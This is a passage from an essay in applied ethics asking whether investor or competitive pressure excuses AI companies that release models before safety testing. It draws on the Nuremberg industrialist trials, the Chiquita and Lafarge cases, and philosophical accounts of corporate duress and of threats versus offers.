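The Farben judges turned the result in *Flick* into a rule. They started from the International Military Tribunal, which had tried the leading Nazis and had asked whether "moral choice was in fact possible" for someone who received a criminal order. They also drew on a French judgment against the steelmaker Hermann Roechling, who had urged the government to conscript young people from occupied countries. They concluded that an order supports the defence only if it leaves the person no moral choice. The defence is not available to anyone who was responsible for the order, did more than it required, or acted on their own initiative.

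Most of the Farben directors met this test. The judges accepted that a director who defied the production schedule, or refused to use slave labour to meet it, would have been treated as a traitor and saboteur. They cited credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of a Farben leader.

The judges reached a different conclusion about Auschwitz, where Farben was building a plant to make synthetic rubber and motor fuel. The government wanted a new rubber plant and told Farben to look for a site in Silesia, but Farben chose Auschwitz on the recommendation of one of its directors, Otto Ambros. It had good industrial reasons, including coal, water and distance from enemy bombers. The judges found that the nearby concentration camp was another important reason, though perhaps not the decisive one, and that Farben planned from the beginning to use the camp's prisoners.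 Farben owned and financed the plant, and intended to keep running it in peacetime.

Farben officials negotiated with the SS for prisoners and applied to the labour office for more workers. In 1942, at the company's instigation, a separate camp was built across the road from the site. Many prisoners who became too weak to work were sent to Birkenau and gassed. In a passage reproduced by the Mazal Library, the judges held that the officials' initiative in obtaining and using this labour ruled out the defence of necessity. They convicted five men of slave labour, all involved in the Auschwitz project. One was Carl Krauch, who allocated workers to the chemical industry. In a letter of January 1944, he had praised his staff's initiative in procuring labour and asked that nobody repress it.

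The judges did not excuse these men for being reluctant. They accepted that Farben would have preferred free workers and had not set out to treat the prisoners inhumanely. The company had even supplied hot soup at noon and some extra clothing at its own expense. But when it could not find free workers, it sought out forced ones. An AI company that would prefer a slower race, and says so, is in a similar position if it takes the first step itself.

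The judges also mentioned two coal mines that Farben had bought control of to supply the plant. The circumstances of the purchase implied that Farben knew voluntary labour could not keep the mines running. Someone who starts a project that can succeed only through wrongdoing can hardly complain later that it left no alternative. The same objection would apply to the example firm's directors if they had signed up for computing power they could afford only by releasing models before testing them.

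Other Farben directors could still rely on the defence, even for Auschwitz. Ambros had told a meeting of the company's technical committee that prisoners were working on the site, but the evidence did not show how much he disclosed. According to an extract in the Mazal Library, the judges were not convinced that the other members knew how actively he and two colleagues had sought prisoners. A criminal court has to establish what each person knew, so this is reasonable as a rule of proof, but it would be too generous as a moral rule because it favours directors who do not ask questions. Aristotle would have blamed them for ignorance that came from carelessness.

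One judge, Paul Hebert, thought the majority had been far too lenient. In his dissent, which the Mazal Library also reproduces, he argued that Farben had largely fixed its own "compulsory" quotas, because its planners, led by Krauch, had fitted the company's capacity to the needs of the war. He also rejected the directors' argument that they would have preferred German workers, writing, "That they would have preferred not to commit a crime is no defense." In another extract in the Mazal Library, he says that Farben worked with the regime without reserve and expected support and rewards in return.

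Hebert's point about the quotas is the most useful for AI companies. A developer may say that investors imposed a launch date or revenue target that its own executives had proposed to attract them. If the example firm's directors had offered an early release during the negotiations, and the investor had only written it into the contract, the directors would be closer to Weiss than to the four men the *Flick* tribunal acquitted.

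### Krupp and the loss of a factory

The Krupp directors described the same system of quotas and labour offices. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's summary, they argued that they had to meet the quotas, that there were not enough other workers, and that the authorities would have punished them severely for refusing. The tribunal convicted eleven of the twelve defendants of crimes involving forced labour and prisoners of war. It sentenced Alfried Krupp, who had owned the firm since 1943, to twelve years in prison and confiscated his property. In 1951, the American High Commissioner released him and reversed the confiscation.

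The judges of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal could find no precedent for applying the necessity defense to industrialists. They observed that the usual cases involved shipwrecked people clinging to something that would hold only one of them, or passengers thrown out of an overloaded lifeboat. They took their test from an American textbook. The defendant must have acted to avoid an evil "both serious and irreparable", with no other adequate means of escape, and the remedy must not have been out of proportion to the evil. This wording does not clearly exclude a financial loss, unlike the German criminal code of the time, which required a danger to life or limb.

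The test was also generous in how it measured pressure. *The Krupp Trial* (1948), a report for the United Nations War Crimes Commission on the case, shows that the judges considered the pressure's effect on the particular defendant, who needed only an honest belief in the danger. Under the Model Penal Code, a court would also consider whether a person of reasonable firmness could have resisted. The directors had only to raise a reasonable doubt, but they still failed.

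The Krupp defendants failed first because the judges did not believe that the threat had caused their conduct. The judges reasoned that compulsion has to make a person do what they would not otherwise have done, so the defence fails if the person already wanted what the people making the threat wanted. The evidence convinced them that the Krupp firm had an "ardent desire to employ forced labour", and they distinguished the case from *Flick* on this ground.

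A person can want to do something and also be unable to refuse, like a bank clerk who dislikes the bank and would gladly have handed over the money that a gunman demands. It seems odd to say that the clerk was free because the demand was welcome. But the threat does not explain why the clerk handed over the money, and an excuse has to explain why somebody did wrong. In the example firm, the excuse would depend on what the directors had planned before the investor called. If they had already decided to cut the tests to beat a rival, the investor's condition does not excuse that decision.

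The second reason for the failure was proportion, the part of the Nuremberg judgments most relevant to financial pressure. According to *The Krupp Trial*, the judges thought that if the defendants had refused to use slave labour, the worst likely to happen was that Krupp would lose his plant and the others their posts. They plainly did not consider this comparable to what the workers suffered. The defence's own evidence included a document about a German general, Thoenissen, whom the High Command dismissed for refusing to deport French workers. Dismissal was also what the judges expected the directors would have faced.

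The Nuernberg Military Tribunal added that the result would be the same even if the directors had faced greater danger. It wrote that if they had been sent to a concentration camp, they "would not have been in a worse plight" than the thousands of people whom they exposed every day to starvation and air raids. It also noted that these people outnumbered the directors.

A company's lawyer could fairly reply that the Krupp judges were comparing the loss of a factory with slavery. That loss might still outweigh a minor breach of the law, and the textbook test allows for this. But the ruling shows that the survival of a business counts for little when the harm to other people is grave. A director who admits that a model could kill people, but pleads that the firm would otherwise have closed, is citing the kind of loss that the judges thought too small.

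*Krupp* and *IG Farben* are hard to reconcile. Both concerned leaders of huge companies under the same government in the same years, yet the Farben tribunal expected a director who refused to suffer drastic retaliation, while the Krupp tribunal expected him to lose his job. The Krupp judges noted that the firm's officials had influential friends, which may explain part of the difference, but Farben's directors were also prominent. Hebert would have applied the Krupp reasoning to Farben. Anyone who cites these judgments for or against a company should therefore rely more on their principles, which largely agree, than on their findings about how dangerous it was to refuse.

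The Krupp judges also found a "flat contradiction" in the defence. The directors claimed they had to obey every directive, but also that they had taken great risks by defying some to help the workers. For example, the Gestapo had ordered interference with the pregnancies of women from eastern Europe. Krupp's doctor did not want to comply, and the directors said they had fully supported him.

This criticism seems too harsh in one respect. Someone may be able to resist a small order but not a large one, and if every act of resistance proved that a person was free, people under threat would be better off never resisting. On the reading discussed earlier, Aristotle makes pardon depend on evidence of a struggle. Still, resistance that goes unpunished is evidence about how dangerous the next refusal would be. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 can likewise be read as a sign either that the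 company resists the pressure when it can or that the pressure is weaker than people say.

The directors also argued more broadly that the German war economy had been in a great emergency. The judges answered that the laws of war exist for hard-pressed countries, and that letting a country ignore them whenever it thought its position critical would abolish them. ICRC's *United States v. Alfried Krupp et al* quotes the judgment: "They comprise the law for such emergency". Anthropic's original commitment to pause was likewise meant to hold even when rivals were careless.

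### Chiquita pays the paramilitaries

Between 1997 and 2004, the American banana company Chiquita paid about $1.7 million to the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia (AUC), a right-wing paramilitary group that murdered thousands of civilians. Chiquita said it paid to protect its employees. The danger was real, since the AUC's leader had made it clear to the head of Chiquita's Colombian subsidiary that staff and property could be harmed if the company did not pay.

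But Chiquita kept paying the AUC for about seven years. The United States listed the group as a terrorist organisation in 2001, which made paying it a serious federal crime, and the company did not stop. Court papers show that outside lawyers told Chiquita in 2003 to end the payments. They warned that a defence of duress can weaken when payments are repeated, and that staying in a dangerous place was a business decision. Colombia was then the company's most profitable source of bananas. Chiquita sold the subsidiary in 2004, and in 2007 it pleaded guilty and paid a $25 million fine.

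Relatives of the AUC's victims sued Chiquita for damages, and in June 2024 a Florida jury ordered the company to pay about $38 million to the families of eight people. The jurors had to decide, among other things, whether Chiquita had paid the AUC because of an unlawful threat and whether it had lacked any reasonable alternative. These are two of the questions that a company pleading financial pressure has to answer. Chiquita's defence failed, and the company said it would appeal.

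Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict establishes no principle about when a threatened company must leave. The lawyers' warning is more useful. At the first demand, a manager with employees on remote plantations may have had no safe way to refuse. By the third or fourth year, the company had had plenty of time to sell its business and leave, and each new payment was part of a plan to stay. That plan was also part of the reason the employees were in danger, since they would not have needed protection as its employees if the company had left. Repetition counts against Chiquita but not against the vehicle inspector whose daughter is held for half a year, because he has no similar way out.

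Chiquita's plea was stronger than the example firm's because it could point to a threat against people's lives. But the firm's conduct is easier to excuse in one respect, because an untested model may turn out to be harmless, whereas the AUC was certain to use at least some of Chiquita's money for violence.

### Lafarge stays in Syria

The French cement maker Lafarge kept a plant open in northern Syria during the civil war. In 2013 and 2014 it paid about €5.6 million to armed groups, including Islamic State, to let workers and supplies through. Other multinationals had already left the country. Lafarge had moved its foreign staff out in 2012, but its Syrian employees kept working.

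A Paris court handed down convictions in the Lafarge case on 13 April 2026. The company had already pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and agreed to pay about $778 million.

Payments at a militia's checkpoint look like extortion, and a driver who pays to get home alive has as good an excuse as anyone. Lafarge's position was different because, as it admitted in its American plea, it had agreed to pay Islamic State according to how much cement it sold, and its executives had asked the group for help against competitors selling cheaper imported cement. Under the rule from *IG Farben*, these requests for help went beyond anything Islamic State had demanded, much as Weiss's request for a larger quota had gone beyond what the government had demanded.

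The other companies' departure shows that Lafarge could have left too. Leaving would have been expensive, since Lafarge had only recently opened the plant, and local people would have lost their jobs. But because several similar companies left, it is hard to argue that nobody could fairly expect Lafarge to do the same. AI companies could also leave their market, but few large ones have done so yet, so neither they nor their critics have many examples to cite.

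### An investor is not a dictator

The four acquitted men in *Flick* are the best precedent for a company that says it had no choice, but their situation was very different from the example firm's. The state told them what to produce and sent them the workers, and they had reason to fear prison or death if they refused. If an investor withholds money, the firm's directors face neither, and they can look for another job. The firm could resemble those men in only one way, by doing no more than the investor demanded.

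Even that may be difficult to prove. Executives at a start-up choose how much to spend, how many people to hire and which promises to make to raise the next round. The investor's demand usually comes at the end of a negotiation with the company, so finding its origin would mean searching drafts and emails, as the tribunals searched minutes and letters. The example firm's directors would have some evidence that the haste was not their idea if the first draft of the contract allowed six months for testing and the investor struck this out, but not if their own presentation to investors had promised a launch by the spring.

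Other differences favour the AI company. The defendants in these cases were all dealing with people who were already enslaving or killing others, and nobody at Krupp or Chiquita could have thought that the victims might benefit. The directors of an AI company may sincerely believe that their model will help most people who use it, and they may be right. That belief may help to justify releasing the model but, on Aristotle's view of noble aims, it cannot have forced them to release it.

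## Can a company itself be excused, or only the people in it?

The Nuremberg judgments leave open whether a company can have an excuse of its own. This matters because a court can fine a company, and the public can still blame it, after everyone who made the decision has left. The two fullest discussions are by Rich, who asks whether a company can act under duress, and by Silver and Garofalo, who examine the competition excuse, the claim that a firm is excused for wrongs it must commit to survive against its rivals. Both leave limited room for a company to have an excuse, and the example firm would probably not be excused under either.

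Some writers think that only people can deserve blame or excuses. The legal philosopher John Finnis holds that only individual humans are rational and that talk of a company's reasoning is a metaphor. *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory* (Rich, 2016) tries to answer this view. *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law* (Caulfield and Laufer, 2019) complains that scholars too often treat the moral agency of companies as "little more than a means to an end". It would suit a developer to do the same, but it can't consistently claim to be a moral agent when it wants an excuse and then call itself a legal fiction when somebody blames it.

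### Can a company be afraid?

Rich understands duress as an excuse for people overcome by extreme fear. Someone who calmly concludes that their own child's life is worth more than those of thousands of strangers should not be excused, though someone too terrified to see any choice might be. A company can therefore plead duress only if it can feel fear. Rich accepts that the physical sensations of fear occur only in people, but argues that a group can have an emotion made up of its members' feelings, and that this emotion can differ from what each member feels.

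Rich's illustration is a company with three members that runs a website about things it loves. The members agree that they love something if they are happy to see it, are sad when it goes and wish it well. They then vote on a film actor called Ray:

| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy to see Ray | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sad when Ray goes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
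| Wishes Ray well | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No member meets all three conditions, so none of them loves Ray. But each condition is met by a majority of members, so by its own rules the company does love Ray.

A sceptic could reply that this only shows how a voting rule can produce a result no voter holds. Rich has a more convincing example, in which directors spend a year's marketing budget on a Super Bowl advertisement ridiculing a competitor that embarrassed them. Nobody votes on whether to be angry, but a company that cared only about profit would have spent the money differently, so anger must be part of the explanation. On this account, a feeling belongs to the company if it affects what the company does, even if nobody mentions it at the meeting. Someone who dislikes talk of corporate emotions can still ask how much of a decision fear explains.

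### Two boards under threat

Rich tests this with two imaginary arms companies, each with five directors who must vote on selling weapons to a criminal gang. At Guns Ltd., three directors plan to vote against the sale and two for it. The night before the vote, the gang kidnaps one opponent's child and threatens to kill the child. The parent switches sides, and the sale passes three to two. Without the kidnapping the company would have refused, but Rich still denies that it acted under duress, because two of the three votes for the sale came from greed.

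At the other company, The Right Guns, only one director wants the sale. The gang has to kidnap relatives of two of the others to get its majority. The result is again three to two, but two of the three winning votes come from fear. Rich concludes that fear was the dominant reason for the decision and that the company itself acted out of fear.

Rich answers the objection that it is odd for so much to depend on one vote by arguing that we draw similar lines for individuals. For example, Judy has always wanted to take part in a robbery and has almost agreed to join one in return for guitar lessons. Her friend Anne then threatens to stab her if she refuses. The threat frightens Judy, but she cannot plead duress because it was not her main reason for joining in.

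Counting votes works well for Rich's boards because each director has a single motive, but the directors of a start-up usually have several. In the example firm, all five might have wanted both to save their colleagues' jobs and to become rich. Counting how many were afraid would then not help, and one would have to ask what each would have done if the firm's survival had been certain and only the profit had depended on an early release.

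### Why fear is not enough

Rich does not excuse even The Right Guns. Two of its directors voted against the sale but went along with the majority, though nobody had threatened them. Rich thinks they should have done more to stop the crime, "including acting outside of the corporation's voting procedures if necessary". Unlike a terrified individual, a company often has calm people who can step in, so the law can reasonably expect more resistance from it. In the earlier thesis, Rich adds that a member of an organisation who learns of wrongdoing there has a duty, as a member, to make it known, whereas a person who watches a neighbour do wrong is not necessarily responsible for it.

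There are two other reasons for the higher standard. First, people choose to set up a company, usually for their own benefit, and this brings a new and possibly powerful agent into the world. Second, the state gives companies privileges such as limited liability, which means that shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested. If the example firm's model did more damage than the firm could pay for, the victims would bear the rest of the loss, and the firm would be asking those same people to excuse it.

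The same act might therefore be excusable in every individual who took part but not in the company. Rich does allow a company an excuse when fear is pervasive among the people making the decision, and thinks IG Farben could be a real case. Rich also imagines someone threatening all the workers in a factory at night until they hand over explosives, which they know will be used on an empty building. Since nobody else is there to decide, their fear would probably excuse the whole company.

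The example firm would fail this test even if all five directors had been terrified, because Rich's excuse covers fear of harm to people closely connected with the company, not fear that the company will run out of money. The firm would have an even weaker case if two directors had opposed the release, because they could have done more than vote no, such as telling a regulator that the tests were unfinished.

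Large AI developers have many people who could resist in this way, including the senior staff who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing automated AI research. A junior engineer may be able to do little more than sign a statement. But on Rich's view, a company has a weaker claim that it could not help itself if it has senior people who see a danger and nobody is threatening them.

### Firms in a state of nature

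Silver and Garofalo do not need companies to have feelings. They start from *Leviathan* (1651), in which Thomas Hobbes described the "state of nature", a condition in which people have no common authority to protect them from one another. Hobbes thought that people in this condition must still want to follow moral rules, but need not act on them when doing so would make them "prey to others". Silver and Garofalo derive an excuse with two conditions:

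- The agent has no assurance that others will respect the norms that protect it.
- Breaking a norm is necessary to avoid a setback that would probably leave the agent unable to satisfy its vital interests, meaning what it needs to survive and flourish.

Silver and Garofalo illustrate the idea's appeal with Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, who testified to an Irish parliamentary inquiry about lending before the 2008 crash. He said that if the bank had stopped lending, its competitors would have served all the disappointed borrowers within a week. They note that this was neither an admission of wrongdoing nor quite a plea for an excuse. The same is true of most of what AI companies have said about their rivals.

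Silver and Garofalo argue that although companies live under governments, a government protects them from fraud and arson but not from being ruined by a cheaper or better rival, and that much regulation deliberately makes rivals more threatening. They compare the market to a fight to the death that a government stages for public amusement, with rules that would not make the fighters safe. But those fighters are forced to take part, whereas the founders of an AI company chose to enter the market and can leave it alive.

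### Why the excuse would belong to the firm

Silver and Garofalo argue that competition does not usually give employees or managers this excuse, because the state protects them even when their company fails, through courts, police and, in many countries, unemployment benefits and retraining. An order to "do this or you're fired" might amount to duress in some circumstances, but the existence of competitors does not. A manager also can't claim the excuse because the company is their life's work, since that stretches the idea of a vital interest too far. The argument is weaker in countries where losing a job can mean losing medical care, though a well-paid AI executive would rarely face that risk.

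If the people have no excuse, the firm needs one of its own, and Silver and Garofalo show that this takes three controversial premises.

A company can itself be excused only if it is a moral agent distinct from the people in it. Most philosophers who believe such agents exist think a company needs a large workforce or a complex way of making decisions to be one, which rules out many small firms. The example firm might therefore be too small to have an excuse of its own, even though a small start-up is more likely than a large company to go bankrupt.

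Survival must also be one of the firm's vital interests, and whether it is depends on what the firm is for. Silver and Garofalo point out that a company devoted to its shareholders' profits might sometimes do best by going bankrupt. Similarly, if a company with a mission promises to merge with another organisation rather than race, as OpenAI did in 2019, it cannot insist on its own survival no matter what.

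Finally, for a company itself to be excused, its survival must matter morally for its own sake. Many defenders of corporate agency deny that it does, because a company cannot suffer. Silver and Garofalo take no side, but they insist that the moral importance of a firm's staff and shareholders can't excuse the firm, because those people are not in a state of nature and so don't have this excuse themselves.

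This last premise is the hardest to accept. A company's closure seems to matter because of what happens to its employees, customers and investors. If all of them found equally good jobs, products and investments the next day, it is hard to see who would still deserve sympathy.

### How far behind must a firm fall?

Silver and Garofalo propose a limit for readers who accept the premises. A firm has an excuse only if doing the right thing would put it at a substantial competitive disadvantage, after counting any advantages it has elsewhere. The wrong must also be necessary, so the firm loses the excuse if reasonable managers could have found a less unethical strategy that avoided the disadvantage, or if the firm could have absorbed the loss and still come out ahead. The firm must show that its market works this way.

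Suppose the example firm would lose a tenth of its expected customers by finishing the tests, but would still be ahead of its rivals because its model is much cheaper to run. It would have to finish the tests. If customers did not care who launched first, it would have no excuse for hurrying.

Silver and Garofalo also exclude monopolies, firms that have shaped regulation in their own favour, and firms that their government actively protects. If a government shielded an AI developer from failure, for instance as a strategic asset, the developer could not claim that its survival was at stake. Even a successful excuse would be only a moral one, so courts could still punish the company and make it compensate its victims. The people who carried out its policy could also still be blamed.

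The proposed limit is still too generous, because a competitive disadvantage need not threaten a firm's survival. Many companies spend decades in second or third place. Silver and Garofalo say that a disadvantage threatens a firm's vital interests, but for a large developer, or one with a rich parent company, it may only mean slower growth. Their test therefore risks excusing firms that would have fallen behind but survived. AI companies have mostly claimed that they would fall behind, as OpenAI did when it sought more capital in 2024.

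Insecurity among rivals might excuse a company's ruthless treatment of a rival, but it is less clear why it should excuse harm to bystanders. Silver and Garofalo stress that a state of nature exists only between particular parties, so the two sides in a civil war are in one with each other, but comrades on the same side are not. AI companies may be in a state of nature with their rivals, but not with the public, who live under the same laws and have not threatened them. Silver and Garofalo apply their excuse to pollution, which does harm bystanders, without really explaining why it extends that far, and neither of their two conditions limits how much harm the firm may do.

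### Defending the firm at other people's expense

Kavka gives more attention to bystanders in an older discussion of the same idea, *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right*. Kavka distinguishes offensive violations of a moral rule, which aim to gain an advantage over people who keep it, from defensive violations, which aim to avoid losing out to people who break it. In one example, two distrustful rivals are stuck in a lift, each pointing a gun at the other. Aiming a loaded gun at someone is normally wrong, but each may do so here because the other is. Similarly, a manufacturer might pay a bribe to keep a foreign contract when every competitor would pay it.

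Kavka mostly argues that such acts are permissible, which makes this a theory of justification. A footnote adds that people who had a great deal at stake, and whose interests were only barely outweighed by the harm to others, may deserve an excuse or a lighter punishment. A defensive violation is permissible only under four restrictions:

- No effective legal authority enforces the rule.
- The firm is weak enough for its rivals' violations to threaten it.
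- Its failure would seriously damage the vital interests of its owners or employees.
- Its interests outweigh the harm to innocent bystanders and to competitors who keep the rule, as well as the unfairness to those competitors.

To show why the last restriction matters, Kavka imagines the lift full of children who could die in a shootout. It is then highly debatable whether either rival may keep his gun raised. The public is in much the same position as the children when AI companies respond to the risks their rivals create by creating more.

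Kavka also describes a case close to the example firm's. Company X, under pressure from an unscrupulous rival, considers deceptive advertising for a dangerous product. The advertising would hurt consumers and an honest competitor, while X's owners and employees might well cope if X closed. Kavka concludes that the advertising would be wrong. The example firm's release would likewise hurt any competitor that had finished its own tests, because that competitor spent money and lost time on testing.

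Kavka argues that industry leaders have a special responsibility, because if they abandon restraint, others are more likely to copy them and the whole practice may collapse. Financial pressure is a weaker excuse for the largest AI developers, because they have the most influence on what others do and are usually the least likely to go bankrupt if they hold back.

Hughes (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from Kant's ethics. When competitors break a norm that protects third parties, a business typically may not break it too to protect its market position. For example, it may not answer deceptive advertising with its own. But it may leave false information for a competitor's hackers to find, since that harms only the intruder. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes accepts that self-preservation may justify breaking some laws that rivals break. But a business must obey others,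 including laws that define who may use which physical or financial resources, even if it will fail as a result. A firm's survival can therefore carry some moral weight without entitling the firm to put the public at risk.

### Everyone thinks they are defending themselves

The philosopher Joseph Heath, whom Silver and Garofalo quote, objects that defence and attack differ only in "what is going through your mind". In a race, everyone sees themselves as defending against the others, so the distinction makes them all feel entitled to break the rules. AI developers are especially prone to this because each can sincerely say that it is only keeping up, and each new model gives the next company a reason to hurry.

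Silver and Garofalo respond that managers can study competitive advantage, so a firm has to point to more than its own feelings. This works quite well for prices and market shares, but less well when a company fears a model that a rival has not yet built. Silver and Garofalo also accept that a firm may sometimes break a norm first, if it reasonably expects others to do so and would lose out by waiting. Anthropic acted pre-emptively in this sense when it withdrew its commitment to pause, since it said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Under their test, Anthropic would need evidence that waiting for that situation to arise would have put it at a serious disadvantage.

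Heath's solution is to allow a company the excuse only if it has lobbied for rules that would have prevented it from acting wrongly. Silver and Garofalo agree that competition rarely excuses a firm from lobbying, since lobbying costs much less than giving up a product. The condition is also a good test of whether a company would really stop if its rivals did, because such a company should welcome a law that stops them all.

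Amodei's reported request for an antitrust waiver is some evidence that Anthropic meets this condition. The employees' statement is weaker evidence, because their signatures do not commit their employers' lobbyists to anything. A company's whole record matters, because a developer that called for an international agreement but fought every bill that might bind it next year would have helped to sustain the pressure it complains about.

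Opposing a bill does not always have this effect, since a bill may be badly drafted or exempt the most dangerous competitors. The company should then be able to show what version it proposed instead. Support for regulation can also be self-serving. If the largest developers backed a licence too expensive for any newcomer, they would be protecting themselves from competition and could hardly use competition as an excuse afterwards.

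Even an excellent lobbying record would not be enough to excuse a company. In *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*, Mejia and Mass (2024) explain that Heath lets firms compete freely over prices and output, but requires them to avoid or at least minimise "negative externalities", the costs that a business imposes on outsiders. Risk to the public is one such cost. A company that asks for a testing law still has to do what testing it can before it releases a model.

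### Has the public lost the right to complain?

Silver and Garofalo also raise the possibility that the public may lack the standing to blame a company even if the company has no excuse. Blaming it could be hypocritical, since most people would probably break some rules to protect their own vital interests. The public may also be too involved in the company's conduct to blame it, because society set up competitive markets, could foresee that firms would behave badly in them, and enjoys the low prices.

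This argument has some force against politicians who urge AI companies to win a race, or customers who leave any company that falls a few months behind. It has much less force against people who never wanted the race, people in countries that had no say in it, and campaigners who asked for safety rules and lost. The companies are also part of the society that designed the market, and a company that lobbied against safety rules had more influence on that design than most of its potential victims.

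Silver and Garofalo go too far when they say that a public without standing is in a situation "equivalent to their being excused". A student who cheats in exams is in no position to criticize another student for cheating, but the other student has still cheated, and a teacher can say so. Likewise, a company that endangered people without an excuse would still owe them an apology and perhaps compensation, whoever was entitled to demand it. A regulator could also stop a dangerous release without blaming anybody.

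More practically, they conclude that society can change the market so that firms no longer have the excuse. If competition is too valuable to give up, society may have to repair the damage it causes. If competition is not worth the damage, they see a case for public ownership or for a controlled monopoly that "can be held accountable without excuse".

A less drastic reform would be an enforced rule that every AI developer must finish the same safety tests before a release. Companies could then be confident, as they can't be now, that their rivals were also testing, and a developer that skipped the tests could no longer blame competition. The rule would also help the example firm deal with its investor. The directors could answer that an early release was illegal, and the investor would gain nothing by moving its money to a rival bound by the same law.

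## Is an investor who withholds money making a threat?

The example firm's directors may say that their investor threatened them. Duress requires a threat from another person, and someone who acts under a threat can usually shift some of the blame to whoever made it. But an investor who says "no launch, no money" may only be stating its terms. Philosophers distinguish threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if accepting it would make them better off and refusing it would leave them no worse off.

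### Choosing a baseline

Whether a proposal is a threat depends on whether refusing it would leave someone worse off than their baseline, not on how it is worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a robber and a drug company could both say "your money or your life". The robber's victim would normally keep both, so refusing leaves them worse off than normal. The drug company's customer is already ill and stays that way if they refuse. If the example firm refuses its investor, it finishes the tests and gets no money. That is worse than the baseline only if the baseline includes the money.

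The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). Roughly, Nozick thought that you coerce me out of doing something if you credibly tell me that you will make doing it less attractive, and I hold back partly for that reason. His baseline for comparison was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens (a statistical baseline) or what ought to happen (a moral one).

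What usually happens usually matches what morally ought to happen, but the two differ in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. His rule also counts it as a threat when a drug dealer who has always sold an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant favour as well. Morally the dealer should sell nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement.

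Under Nozick's rule, a company short of cash can choose only between two baselines: what usually happens and what ought to happen. It will always prefer a baseline in which it gets the money, but it can't choose one in which strangers fund it if they neither usually do so nor ought to.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which draws on American court decisions, defines coercion in terms of rights instead. It holds that a proposal coerces someone only if it threatens to leave them worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right, and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. What counts as a reasonable choice depends partly on the demand. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but refusing would be a reasonable choice if the demand were to commit murder.

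Wertheimer accepted that different baselines suit different disputes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. The moral baseline seems to fit here, because directors who blame their investor are claiming it wronged them.

### Can an offer coerce?

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objects to building rights into the definition of coercion. People who argue about whether low wages coerce workers think they are arguing about freedom, but a definition like Wertheimer's would turn this into an argument about justice. On Zimmerman's own account, an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from having something better.

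Zimmerman illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach and plans to offer him a terrible job when his only alternative is to starve. The other had no part in the kidnapping but reaches the man first and offers him the same terms. Both exploit the man, but only the kidnapper's offer coerces him. Similarly, someone who secretly buys up all the penicillin and charges an outrageous price coerces the sick, while someone who charges that price after an accident leaves them with the last stock only exploits the sick.

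An investor would fail this test if, for example, it had a veto over the example firm's new shareholders and used it to turn away a fund that would have let the firm finish testing. The investor's own offer would then be coercive. Zimmerman thinks the reason for blocking an alternative can also matter, so the verdict might change if the investor rejected the fund because it suspected fraud. If nobody has blocked the alternatives, a firm whose only offer is a bad one is unlucky, and perhaps exploited, but it hasn't been coerced.

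Kiener's *Coercion* describes Joel Feinberg's case of a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother has sex with him. The millionaire did not cause the illness or block other help, but Feinberg thought the offer coercive because the woman "has no choice" but to accept or suffer something unacceptable. An AI company's directors could similarly argue that they have no choice but to accept an investor's terms or face insolvency.

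Using Feinberg's view this way has two problems. First, he measured pressure by how bad the alternatives seem to the recipient, so a sufficiently tempting offer can coerce. A director who could not bear to miss a fortune would count as coerced by an investor who offered one. Second, he was mainly asking whether people validly consent to something dangerous to themselves. The mother's consent may well be invalid, but it does not follow that she would be blameless if the millionaire had asked her to poison somebody else's child. Kiener points out that pressure may count as coercion for one purpose but not for another. For example, a threat to break my window wrongfully interferes with me, but it hardly reduces my blame if I kill someone to prevent the damage.

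### Four versions of the investor

The example firm's investor could be in at least four positions, and the two baselines agree on only two of them.

| What happens if the firm finishes its tests | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what the firm has a right to |
|---|---|---|
| A new investor declines to invest | Offer | Offer |
| An existing investor declines a further round | Threat, if it has always paid before | Offer |
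| An investor breaks a binding promise to pay | Threat | Threat |
| A lender calls in a debt it is entitled to call | Threat, if it has usually let the loan run | Offer to wait |

A new investor owes the firm nothing and has never paid it anything. Only a view like Feinberg's could make its proposal coercive.

The case is harder if the investor paid for three earlier rounds without asking about release dates and now makes a fourth depend on one. Zimmerman discusses a donor who has supported a college for years and says the money will stop unless the college admits more women. He calls this a coercive threat, although the donor has no duty to give and the demand may be just. By the same reasoning, the investor is making a threat. On Wertheimer's view it is not, because the firm has no right to a fourth round. The statistical baseline, or what the firm could normally expect, is also uncertain,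 because if the two sides negotiated each round from scratch, the firm could expect another negotiation but not another payment. Zimmerman also accepts that a seller who raises a price does not coerce customers who can do better elsewhere, so the threat would not coerce a firm with other willing investors.

An investor makes the clearest threat when it says it will break a promise to pay. Suppose it has signed a contract to pay in March, with no conditions about the model, and in February it says it will pay only if the firm releases the model early. This is a threat because the firm is entitled to the money and expects it. But it meets only half of Wertheimer's test, which also requires that the firm had no reasonable choice but to do what the investor demanded. A threat to withhold $50 million might leave the firm no reasonable choice but to accept $40 million instead, but it is much less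 clear that it could leave the firm no reasonable choice but to endanger people who have nothing to do with the contract.

A lender entitled to demand repayment at any time does not appear to threaten the firm with a wrong. But some philosophers who define coercion by wrongs make an exception for lawful acts tied to an improper demand, as in blackmail. Kiener's example is a person who threatens to report someone's crimes unless the offender joins a clinical trial. A lender who says "release the model or repay us" is using the debt to get something other than the repayment it is owed. The comparison with blackmail is weaker if the lender honestly believes that early sales are its only chance of getting its money back, since the demand for release is then related to the debt.

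### Economic duress

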